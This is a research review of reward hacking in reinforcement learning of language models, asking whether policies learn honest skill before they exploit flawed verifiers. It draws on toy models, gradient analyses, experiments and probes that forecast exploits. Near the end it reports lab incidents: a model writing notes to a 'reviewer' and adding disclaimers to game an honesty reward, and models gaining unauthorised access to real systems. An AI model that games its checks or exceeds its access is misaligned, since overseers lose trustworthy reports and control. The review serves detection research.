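In one setting of their multiplication experiments, each accepted error worked on only one prompt. Training without a KL penalty lowered the average hack share by 0.104. With β = 0.3, the share stayed at its starting value, as the formula predicts, but accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. A strong KL penalty thus preserves the starting model's mix of honest answers and exploits, even when training would otherwise have improved it.

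*SimHack* also needs more than the starting model to make its forecasts. It describes each prompt by the probabilities of different kinds of behaviour, but it needs a few reference training runs to learn how rewards strengthen, weaken and spread those behaviours.

The weakest form of the inherited view is hard to refute, because a policy has to write an exploit at least once before training can reinforce it. The stronger claim is that an exploit's probability in the starting model determines its probability after training. This fits Zhang's leaky tests fairly well but fails in *Countdown-Code*. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Zhang's false positives were specific to one task, while rewriting the test works on every problem. They present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured in either setting how training on one prompt affects exploitation on the others.

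## Whether the clean-first mechanism survives in reinforcement learning

The three views first disagree about the mechanism. Supervised networks tend to fit clean labels first because correctly labelled examples outnumber similar mislabelled ones and cancel their gradients. The skill-first view can rely on this result only if something in reinforcement learning opposes the verifier's errors in the same way. Such opposition exists for errors that work on a single prompt, but not for an exploit that works on every prompt. Whether the policy learns the skill or that exploit first then depends mostly on how common the exploit is at the start and how fast the policy learns to solve the task.

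### What changes when the policy writes its own data

Three differences from supervised learning affect the order:

- A policy trains on an accepted error only after writing it, which delays rare exploits.
- A flipped label pulls a classifier away from the answer that similar, correctly labelled examples support. When a verifier accepts both a correct answer and an exploit, the update reinforces both at the expense of rejected responses. The two compete only because probabilities must add up to 1.
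- Unlike a randomly flipped label, an exploit such as the lone "{" is a pattern that the policy can repeat on the next prompt, and no clean majority opposes it.

The last two differences count against the skill-first view, but the GRPO advantage gives it some support. As a classifier learns the clean labels, the flipped ones have more error left to correct, so their relative influence grows. With an accept-or-reject verifier, each accepted response instead gets a smaller advantage as the verifier accepts more of the group. An exploit that turns up after the policy has learned to solve a prompt therefore gets little reinforcement on that prompt. This protection has no counterpart in the supervised case, but it is limited to prompts the policy has learned to solve.

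### Wrong answer keys behave like wrong labels

The closest test of the supervised result trains the policy with a faulty answer key. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced between 10% and 90% of the answers to 800 maths problems with wrong ones. They call a wrong label *inactive* if the policy never produces that answer. The verifier then rejects every response to the problem, so all the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on training. A wrong label is *active* if the policy sometimes produces that answer, which training then reinforces.

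One run trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on problems where half of the labels were wrong. The researchers compared the policy's most common answer to each problem with the true answer. At first, accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, but later accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones fell behind. Similarly, a classifier often assigned mislabelled photographs to their true class before it learned the wrong label.

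Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise to shared parameters, since practice on correctly labelled problems also helps with the others. They prove a condition for this to outweigh the wrong labels. If ρ is the share of wrong labels, the net push towards the correct answer is

$$\gamma(1-\rho)\,G_c - \rho\,G_n$$

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much of the progress on correctly labelled problems carries over to wrongly labelled ones. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 1, the push is proportional to 1 − 2ρ, the same factor as for a two-class classifier. If γ is 0.5 instead, the push reverses once a third of the labels are wrong. The theorem also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong answer listed in the key, so part of the conclusion is assumed.

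A second result suggests that the answers that emerge early are mostly correct. It comes from a method that replaces a label with the policy's most common answer once that answer has become steadily more frequent. With half of the labels wrong and inactive, this raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. Ordinary training with 10% of the labels wrong reached 44.5.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that policies trained on noisy labels showed signs of collapse on AIME problems later in training, after 400 steps, while a policy trained on clean labels kept improving. Five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO on the noisy data.

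Something like the clean-first order survives when each error is specific to one problem. But a faulty answer key is a poor model of an exploit, because learning the wrong answer to one problem earns no reward on the next.

### A race between two strategies

An invented toy model illustrates what happens when the exploit works everywhere. Its time units don't correspond to training steps.

On every prompt, the policy either makes an honest attempt or uses the exploit. The verifier always accepts the exploit. It accepts honest attempts only when they are correct, which happens with probability s(t), and s rises as the policy learns. Each update multiplies the probability of a strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with its average reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exploit's average reward is 1 and that of honest attempts is s(t). If x is the share of attempts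 that use the exploit, its log-odds therefore grow at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x} = 1 - s(t)$$

The exploit gains whenever honest attempts fail, so its total gain is the area between the honest success-rate curve and 100%.

Suppose that the exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 attempts, which means log-odds of −9.21, and that honest success follows

$$s(t) = 1 - 0.8\,e^{-t/T}$$

Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time at first and almost always in the end. T sets how long this takes. The exploit's log-odds rise by a total of 0.8T, which is 4 for a fast learner (T = 5) and 16 for a slow one (T = 20).

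| Time | Fast learner: true reward | Fast learner: exploit share | Slow learner: true reward | Slow learner: exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.3% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.4% | 0.42 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 71% |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.03 | 96% |

The fast and slow learners start with the same skill, verifier and exploit. The fast learner never uses the exploit in more than about 0.5% of attempts. The slow learner's true reward peaks near 0.50 at about t = 11 and then collapses, with the exploit reaching half of all attempts at about t = 17. The dividing line between these outcomes is at T ≈ 11.5, where the total gain cancels the starting log-odds.

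In this model, the exploit's starting frequency matters only through its logarithm, so a rarer exploit is delayed only a little. Making it ten times rarer raises the gain it needs by 2.3, which moves the slow learner's halfway point from about t = 17 to t = 25.

A limit on honest skill makes more difference. If the fast learner's success rate levels off at 90% instead of approaching 100%, the exploit's log-odds keep growing by 0.1 per unit of time, because honest attempts still fail 10% of the time. True reward stays above 0.8 from about t = 10 until after t = 30, but the exploit reaches half of all attempts at about t = 57. On a plot, this would look like a very clear case of the policy learning skill first. The same logic fits Wu and Tang's coding runs, where honest reward was scarce because the policy solved few problems, and the exploit soon dominated.

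None of these runs has a skill-first order in the strict sense, however. The log-odds of the hack share, which compare accepted errors with correct answers, change at the rate

$$(1-s) - \frac{\dot{s}}{s}$$

The hack share falls only while skill's proportional growth rate exceeds the failure rate of honest attempts. If the two rates are equal, the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays fixed, as on the inherited view. For the slow learner, the failure rate is higher from the start, so the hack share climbs from 0.0005 to 0.009 by t = 5 and to almost 0.10 by t = 10. With an onset threshold of 5 percentage points, exploitation would still appear to begin at about t = 10, when true reward has nearly peaked.

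### How much depends on the update rule

The model assumes that the policy has only two strategies, that every prompt is equally hard, and that skill improves on a fixed schedule no matter how rarely the policy practises. These assumptions do not hold in real training. With less practice at the honest strategy, the slow learner would probably improve more slowly, and the exploit would take over even sooner.

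The multiplicative update is the most consequential assumption, because it lets a rare exploit grow as fast, in log-odds, as a common one. Plain gradient ascent doesn't. If a single parameter controls the choice between the two strategies, the rate becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x} = x(1-x)\,(1-s)$$

At the starting frequency, the extra factor is about 1/10,000. The exploit therefore needs an accumulated failure of about 10,000, rather than 9.21, to reach half of all attempts. The slow learner accumulates only 16, so its exploit share would stay close to 0.01% for the whole run.

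Rad and colleagues find the same factor in their analysis of GRPO, which sorts responses into good and bad ones. They compare training to natural selection. A type of response spreads if it earns more reward than average, and a type that starts with zero probability never appears. Their equations assume the exact average over all possible responses, but the samples in a real run may often not include such a rare exploit.

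Real training probably falls between these two rules. In the mathematics runs of Huang and colleagues, an exploit had no visible effect on the rewards for about 450 steps and then took over quickly, which would be surprising if rare exploits could hardly grow. Adam rescales small gradients, and rewarding an exploit on one prompt can make it more likely on others. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which conditions favour the exploit than for predicting when it will take over.

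### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues replace the two strategies with a general condition for gradient ascent with a fixed verifier. They divide all responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let v be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The log-odds of the hack share, z = log(p_H/p_G), then change at the rate

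$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)\Big[(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The hack share q grows exactly when the bracket is positive. The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. It is proportional to q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewards. Once an exploit has begun to spread, this term therefore helps it spread further.

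The first term is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the direction that separates correct responses from rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. If it is negative, learning the task counteracts the exploit, and the hack share falls as long as the leakage outweighs the hack bias.

A growing hack share doesn't immediately reduce correctness. True reward falls only when the loss from the shift towards errors, pq̇, exceeds the gain from higher acceptance, (1 − q)ṗ. Moya and colleagues prove that the loss exceeds the gain at some point in a run if and only if the run contains an earlier policy with lower verifier reward and higher true reward than a later one.

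The two-strategy model shows where a real skill-first order could come from. With plain gradient ascent and one parameter for the choice of strategy, successful and failed honest attempts have the same v, so the leakage is zero. Only the hack bias remains, and it is tiny for a rare exploit. Now add a second parameter that raises the success rate s of honest attempts. The leakage becomes −(1 − s), and the hack share grows only if

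$$q > \frac{1-s}{1+(1-s)^2}$$

When honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the hack share has to exceed 0.49 to grow. At 90% success, the threshold falls to 0.10. A hack share between these values would at first fall as the policy learned the task, and might start to rise once little was left to learn. In that case the policy would learn the skill strictly before the exploit, even if the exploit wasn't rare. This order requires gradient steps that improve honest work directly. Training would also be slow by the time the hack share started to rise, because almost every response would already pass.

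Moya and colleagues tested their condition on a *contextual bandit*, a simplified task in which the policy picks one response per prompt from a fixed list. They used eight prompts with 48 responses each, so they could compute every gradient exactly. The policy started with an acceptance rate of two thirds, and they varied only how many of the accepted responses were errors. In this set-up, the initial leakage is −1 and the initial hack bias is 4q.

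| Starting hack share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | True reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Falls throughout |

Exploitation was absent, late or immediate, depending on the starting hack share. A small neural network that learned its own features gave the same three results. But in the middle row, exploitation looks late only on a plot of true reward. The hack share in that row rose from the beginning, so the policy did not learn skill before exploiting the verifier, even though true reward rose and then fell.

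But the starting hack share isn't enough to predict the outcome. The researchers kept it at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. One feature separates correct responses from errors. When the rejected responses were on the same side of it as correct responses, the leakage was +1 and true reward fell after a brief rise. When they were on the same side as errors, the leakage was −3 and true reward rose throughout the period shown. Pushing the policy away from rejected responses also pushes it away from similar responses. If most rejected responses are honest attempts with a small mistake, training may therefore also push the policy away from some honest work.

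In a further experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace six digits according to a rule table. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 sampled responses, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The direction of both changes was the same in all five seeds.

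This confirms that exploitation can take over very quickly when it is common at the start, since 56% of accepted responses were already copied hints. A second fine-tuning mixture started with a hack share of 61%, so no language model run matches the bandit runs that started at 0.1 or 0.3.

### Errors that many prompts share

The bandit analysis pools all prompts, so it doesn't account for how many prompts an exploit works on. Li and colleagues varied this number in their multiplication task. On each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong two-digit number. In some runs, the wrong number was different for every problem. In others, several problems shared one, and at the extreme all 64 did. The false-positive rate was the same in every run.

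Before training, an average of 12.8% of the accepted responses to each problem were wrong. After training, this hack share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own error, but rose to 16.0% when all problems shared one. True accuracy rose in both cases, from about 44% to 97% with separate errors and to 84% with a shared error.

Shared parameters explain the difference. Where the verifier accepts a given wrong number, training makes that number more likely. On problems where the verifier rejects it, the number earns less than the average response, so training makes it less likely, and part of that change carries over to the problems where it would have passed. Suppose that the verifier accepts the number on a fraction u of problems and that the policy's overall pass rate is V. The number earns 1 − V more than average where it passes and V less where it fails. If the policy produces it equally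 often everywhere and the effects carry over equally, the net push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The problems that reject an error counteract it, as the clean majority of labels counteracts mislabelled examples. This effect is almost as strong for an error that passes on only one problem out of 64 as it is for a randomly flipped label. It is absent for an error that passes on every problem, as it is for a visible mark that appears only on mislabelled photographs. The push toward such a universal error is 1 − V, which is nearly the growth rate in the two-strategy model while the exploit is rare.

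To check that sharing a network was the cause, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy. Accuracy then barely changed with the number of problems that accepted an error, and stayed at about 96% even when all 64 accepted the same one. This is strong causal evidence, at least for a network with about 100,000 parameters and errors that the researchers planted in advance.

Whether training amplifies a shared error, as opposed to merely suppressing it less, is much less clear. The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is smaller than its standard error of 0.050. The ten seeds ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and five of them finished below the starting value. The learning rate also matters a lot:

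| Learning rate (Adam) | Change in hack share, one problem per error | Change in hack share, one error for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |

The shared error did better than the separate ones in every row. But the same error on the same problems can shrink or take over depending on the learning rate, and at the highest rate shown, even errors that work on a single problem spread. Adam's large steps evidently change which accepted answer becomes dominant, not just the speed of training.

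### When the exploit comes first

The difference u − V falls during training as the pass rate V rises. If the verifier accepts an error on 70% of problems, training reinforces that error (+0.2) when the policy passes half the time and suppresses it (−0.2) when the policy passes 90% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that training can amplify an error early and suppress it later, which is the opposite of learning genuine skill before exploiting false positives.

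The two-strategy model produces this course if the exploit works on only 70% of prompts and the policy can't tell which ones. Its log-odds then grow at the rate 0.7 − s(t). With the slow learner and an exploit that starts at 1 in 100 attempts:

| Time | Honest success rate | Exploit share | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 21% | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 34% | 0.41 |
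| 20 | 0.71 | 38% | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 24% | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 6% | 0.84 |

True reward stalls while the exploit spreads, then recovers once honest attempts have a higher expected reward than the exploit. A developer who stopped the run at t = 15 because exploitation was rising would lose half of the skill the policy was about to learn. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar recovery in arithmetic when their verifier accepted an exploit 80% of the time instead of always.

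Li and colleagues infer the early amplification from their formula and report no run that shows it. They checked how well the formula predicts the exact effect of one problem on another. A version that uses the measured gradients predicted the direction correctly for 70% of individual problems, but the simple u − V version did so for only 53%, hardly better than chance. The effects that the formula leaves out were about as large as those it includes.

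Part of the problem is that u counts prompts equally, while the push from training depends on where the policy already produces the error. If the policy produces it almost exclusively on prompts that accept it, training has little chance to penalize it on the prompts that reject it. In most of the multiplication runs, earlier fine-tuning had concentrated each error on the problems that accepted it. When the starting model instead produced the shared error about equally often on all problems, training suppressed it at every value of u below 1.

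The same consideration limits the exploit-first case. A capable policy can often learn which prompts an exploit works on, and training then gives it no incentive to drop the exploit on those prompts if it can't solve them.

### Which conditions give which order

Putting the theory together with the experiments gives a different prediction for each kind of error:

| Verifier error | Honest learning | Expected course | Support |
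|---|---|---|---|
| Works on one or a few prompts | Possible on most prompts | Skill rises and the hack share stays flat or falls | Multiplication runs, early phase with faulty answer keys |
| Works everywhere, rare at the start | Fast, and close to 100% in the end | Skill rises and the exploit stays rare | Two-strategy model |
| Works everywhere, rare at the start | Slow, or limited | True reward rises, then falls | Two-strategy model, mathematics runs with a judge |
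| Works everywhere, common at the start | Any but very fast | True reward falls early | Bandit and digit-replacement runs |
| Works on most prompts, and the policy can't tell which | Eventually better than the exploit | The exploit spreads first, then gives way to skill | Formula only, with a similar case in arithmetic |

The third row best matches what people usually mean by "the model learned the task and then started cheating". This pattern requires an exploit that is rare but general, and a task that the policy learns slowly or can't fully master. Those conditions are plausible for hard problems with a judge model, so the pattern may well be common without being a general property of reinforcement learning. Easy and hard prompts in the same run can belong in different rows.

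No language model experiment has yet independently varied the exploit's starting frequency, the number of prompts it works on and the speed of honest learning. The number of prompts would be fairly easy to measure. Li and colleagues note that researchers can use per-prompt gradients to calculate how much of an error's probability falls on prompts that accept it, and suggest starting with the responses Zhang released from the leaky coding tests.

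## Whether exploits that appear late are also learned late

When an exploit takes over at step 400, the policy may have found it only a few steps earlier. It may also have produced the exploit from the start, but too rarely for anyone to notice, like the invented exploit whose frequency doubled every 35 steps. Or it may have been able to fool the verifier for some time while still solving most problems without doing so. The policies that Wu and Tang trained tried to rewrite the tests from the first step but succeeded only later. All of these histories can look the same on a plot of verifier reward and true reward, so researchers have tried to measure what a policy has learned before its behaviour changes.

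### A late onset in a coding run

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this for a 14-billion-parameter coding model. They trained it with GRPO on 3,200 programming-contest problems. The verifier ran an incomplete set of tests and had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, not used in training, gave the true reward. Both scores are the fraction of tests a program passes.

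The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers divided the programs that scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests into three kinds:

| Kind of program | Score on the complete tests | Course during training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust honest solution | At least 0.8 | Most common early, then declines |
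| Narrow honest solution | Between 0.1 and 0.8 | Spreads before the exploits do |
| Exploit | Below 0.1 | Spreads last, to about 65% of all responses |

Sustained exploitation began at about step 164, if its onset is defined as the first time exploits made up at least 25% of responses in two evaluations in a row. By then, true reward had been falling for about 60 steps.

Part of this delay comes from the definitions. A narrow solution satisfies the verifier but fails some of the complete tests, so by a strict standard it is also an accepted error. Lyu and colleagues' 5-point threshold would have given an earlier onset than a threshold of 25%.

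### What the policy could explain before the onset

Beigi and colleagues measured three abilities that a policy might need to exploit a verifier deliberately:

- judging whether a program solves the problem
- predicting whether the incomplete tests would accept it
- explaining how it could pass those tests without solving the problem

They showed every checkpoint the same problems and finished programs, some of them exploits, and asked one question about each ability. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 5. Because the programs stayed the same, a change in the scores reflects a change in the policy rather than in the programs it was writing.

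The three abilities passed the same threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, all well before the exploit's onset at step 164. The policy's reasoning during training was less informative, since about a third of the explanations elicited by the direct questions never appeared in it.

The date for the first ability is misleading because a clear judgement scores well even if it is wrong. At step 40, the policy still described 82% of the exploits as correct solutions and acknowledged that only 11% were wrong. The share it acknowledged as wrong rose to 34% at step 80, 52% at step 140 and 74% at step 200. So the policy didn't recognise most exploits as wrong until shortly before the onset.

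The third ability is better evidence of early learning. An answer that identifies no way for the program to cheat the tests normally gets a low score, so a high score requires roughly the right diagnosis. But explaining an exploit is easier than inventing one, especially when the policy is asked whether there is a trick. A policy that could explain an exploit at step 103 might not have been able to write it.

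One example in the paper shows the opposite order, with the policy submitting an exploit before it recognised it as one. At step 40, the policy described the exploit as a correct solution. At step 80, it submitted the same exploit but was unsure whether it was correct. By step 140, it acknowledged that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass.

These dates also matter for the skill-first view. True reward peaked at about step 100, almost exactly when the ability to explain exploits passed its threshold. Exploit-specific learning therefore began well before the visible takeover, but most of the honest improvement still came earlier. (The threshold is arbitrary, and the ability was presumably growing for some time before it got there.)

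The researchers found similar timing in the network's internal activations. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones, and tracked the resulting direction across checkpoints. The three directions emerged at about steps 22, 43 and 96. The same judges' scores defined these directions, so this isn't independent confirmation. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also reports signals in activations before exploits become visible, but these appear earlier in a single response, not earlier in training.

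Removing all three directions from the 14-billion-parameter policy lowered its exploit rate by 26 percentage points, while its coding accuracy without a verifier fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also made narrow honest solutions rarer and ordinary failures more common. The directions therefore seem to matter for satisfying the tests in general, including by exploiting them.

### Forecasting the takeover

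To forecast exploitation, Beigi and colleagues used the share of the fixed exploits on which the policy scored at least 4 for all three abilities. This share reached 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before the onset.

They then took 200 checkpoints from before the onset and grouped them by combined score and current exploit rate. The table gives the average exploit rate 20 steps later:

| Combined score | Exploit rate now under 5% | Now 5–15% | Now 15–30% |
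|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

All the checkpoints in the first column showed almost no exploitation, but 20 steps later, those with a high combined score were exploiting the verifier in more than a third of responses. That is a higher rate than in the top right-hand cell, where checkpoints started with a much higher exploit rate but had a low combined score.

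However, I would expect some of this from timing alone. Checkpoints with a high score tend to come later in training, so the step number might predict much of the same rise. A forecast should be more accurate than one based on the step number alone. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than 200 independent cases would be.

### Correcting the reward, then restoring the flaw

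The strongest evidence that behaviour can hide what a policy has learned comes from changing the reward partway through training. Beigi and colleagues copied a policy at about step 180, when it exploited the verifier in 40% of its responses and had a combined score of 0.74. They then trained each copy with a different reward.

With the complete tests as the reward, the exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed verifier after 80 steps, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. This suggests that training had not removed the exploit, even though it had nearly disappeared from the policy's programs.

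The paper describes this as a 7.5-fold acceleration, but that comparison is generous because the original policy started without the later policy's experience of the exploits. A fairer comparison is with the original policy shortly before the onset. In the table above, checkpoints with a high score and an exploit rate under 5% reached a rate of 37% in 20 steps. The corrected policy, which also had a high score, went from 3% to 25% in 22 steps. Correcting the reward seems to have returned the policy to roughly its condition just before the takeover, not to its condition at the start.

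Two other changes to the reward also suggest that the policy had learned more than a fixed habit. When the researchers repaired two of the three weaknesses, the policy switched to the remaining one, which accounted for 85–91% of its exploits 60 steps later. The policy became better at explaining that weakness 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. With random rewards, the combined score dropped to about 0.15 over 70 steps, but this is harder to interpret because random rewards may also make a policy's answers worse in general.

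The judges' scores seem reliable enough. The two models agreed on 94% of the labels in an audit of 600 answers, and human annotators agreed with them on 92%. But this agreement can't show that the scores measure what they are named for, as the first ability illustrates.

The range of models is a more serious limit. The detailed dates and the reward changes come from the 14-billion-parameter model. For the others, the paper mainly compares scores at the end of training:

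| Model | Combined score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 48% |

These figures show that ability and exploitation tend to go together, but not which comes first. The Llama model had the highest score but not the highest exploit rate, so being able to explain an exploit doesn't determine how often a policy uses it.

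### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

Questions about exploits measure what a policy can explain. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the probability that a policy will actually write an exploit while that probability is still too low to observe. Its method was *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the policy on exploits, without any reasoning in the examples. This copy is the *donor*.
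2. Have the donor answer the same problems again, this time with reasoning, and collect the reasoning that ends in an exploit.
3. Give the original policy the first few words of that reasoning and let it finish the response.
4. Count the exploits, giving less weight to openings that the policy itself would rarely have written.

For m responses to a problem, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

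E_i is 1 if response i is an exploit and 0 otherwise. p(y_i) and q(y_i) are the probabilities that the policy and the donor, respectively, would write the opening words of response i.

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening 10% of the time and the policy writes it once in 100,000 responses. Half of the responses that continue from this opening are exploits. In 1,000 samples, about 100 have the opening and 50 of those become exploits, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The estimated exploit rate is 50 × 0.0001/1,000, or 5 in a million. Finding one exploit by sampling the policy directly would take about 200,000 responses.

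This works only if the donor's openings include the ones that usually lead the policy to an exploit. EleutherAI tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, which the group fine-tuned on examples of exploits instead of training it with reinforcement learning. It compared the estimates with exploit rates from direct counting:

| Fine-tuning checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 2.9 in 10,000 |
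| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 25 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates are far too low, and the last one isn't a valid probability, which shows how noisy the method is. The first estimate is less than one exploit per 300 million responses, but the measured rate was about one per 3,400. At that rate, a run with 256 responses per step would produce an exploit about every 13 steps.

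The estimates were too low because the donor's reasoning is about exploitation from the first few words, and most early exploits didn't come from such reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of the 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI concludes that the early exploits look accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the verifier, and that only later exploits look deliberate.

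This fits the example in which a policy submitted an exploit at step 40 and thought it was correct. An exploit could start by accident and become more common because the verifier rewards it, before the policy understands it. If so, the behaviour could start early even if *deliberate* exploitation starts late. However, fine-tuning on exploits differs from discovering them through reward, and a search for suspicious words can miss intentions that the policy doesn't write down.

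Rising estimates predicted which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. Using only the first two or three checkpoints, the method ranked all six types that exceeded it above all ten cases that didn't. But eight of those ten cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly separated models trained to exploit from models that weren't. That is far easier than forecasting a single reinforcement learning run.

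### Exploits that a policy can find but hardly uses

A policy that can exploit a verifier early in training doesn't always come to rely on exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on coding problems with exploitable verifiers and hints about how to exploit them. Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed verifier's reward and a secure verifier's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself.

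Even that gap overstates how much the policy learned about exploits. Many of the responses that contributed to it were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. A slowly widening gap between verifier reward and true reward therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is progressing toward a deliberate exploit.

The group then fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed similar ability, each finding about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20B still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

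This isn't a fixed trait of Qwen models. The 325 runs behind *SimHack* all trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on coding problems, and in many of them exploits came to make up at least half of the responses. These runs also suggest that chance discovery causes some of the delay:

- **Repeated runs differ.** The median onset in five runs differed by an average of 24% from the median in five other runs with the same settings.
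- **More samples can bring the onset forward.** Sampling more responses per problem gives the policy more chances to write a rare exploit. It also changes the updates in other ways, so discovery may not be the whole explanation.
- **The most common early error need not be the one that spreads.** In one environment, programs that passed only the visible examples were mostly just incorrect at first, and few had the examples' answers written into them. The latter eventually dominated.

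The last of these is a problem for any early check that counts all accepted errors together, because most of those errors may be harmless mistakes while the exploit that will later become dominant is still rare.

### Greater capability and longer training

Some exploits appear only in more capable policies, and people sometimes cite these as examples of exploits that appear late. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on four simulated tasks with nine flawed rewards. For five of these rewards, more capable policies ended up with lower true reward. For four of the five, true reward dropped abruptly as the network grew.

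In one task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. The stopped car never arrived.

The comparison is between separate policies with different network sizes. It shows that the small policies didn't adopt this strategy, but not when during training the large ones did. A large policy could have used it almost from the beginning. The threshold Beigi and colleagues found between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is also a difference between models, whereas the sequence of steps in their main run occurred within a single model.

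An exploit that appears late may also be learned late, because training makes a policy more capable. Pan and colleagues used the number of training steps as one measure of capability, and in an Atari game the true reward first rose with the flawed reward, then fell as training continued. If an exploit requires a skill that the policy lacks at first, it may appear late because the policy could not have used it earlier.

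In the same work, the researchers measured how closely the flawed and true rewards agreed across 30 attempts by a policy. The two rewards agreed more closely for checkpoints from the first 1% of training than for fully trained ones. A flawed reward can therefore look like a better measure early on, because the policy hasn't yet reached the situations in which the reward fails.

### When laboratories noticed exploits

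Labs' accounts of their own training runs give some idea of when they noticed exploitation, but rarely of when it began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a tendency to exploit its rewards that the company did not detect until late in training. The tendency may have begun much earlier.

During training in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview started writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour.

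That decision assumes that the earlier checkpoint was better in some lasting way, which is plausible. But Anthropic gives no exploit rates or measurements of what the checkpoint could already do, so we can't tell from this case whether the model learned the exploit as recently as it began using it. Changing the environments was probably as important as returning to the earlier checkpoint, given how quickly exploitation returned in the coding experiment once the flaw was available again.

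Checks can also miss problems in a finished model. Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and says that its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment this severe. The audits missed some bad behaviour that appeared under other conditions.

### How long a clean early checkpoint stays clean

If a large audit of an early checkpoint finds hardly any exploits, exploits can't have supplied much of the reward by that point, and most of the improvement in verifier reward is likely to be genuine.

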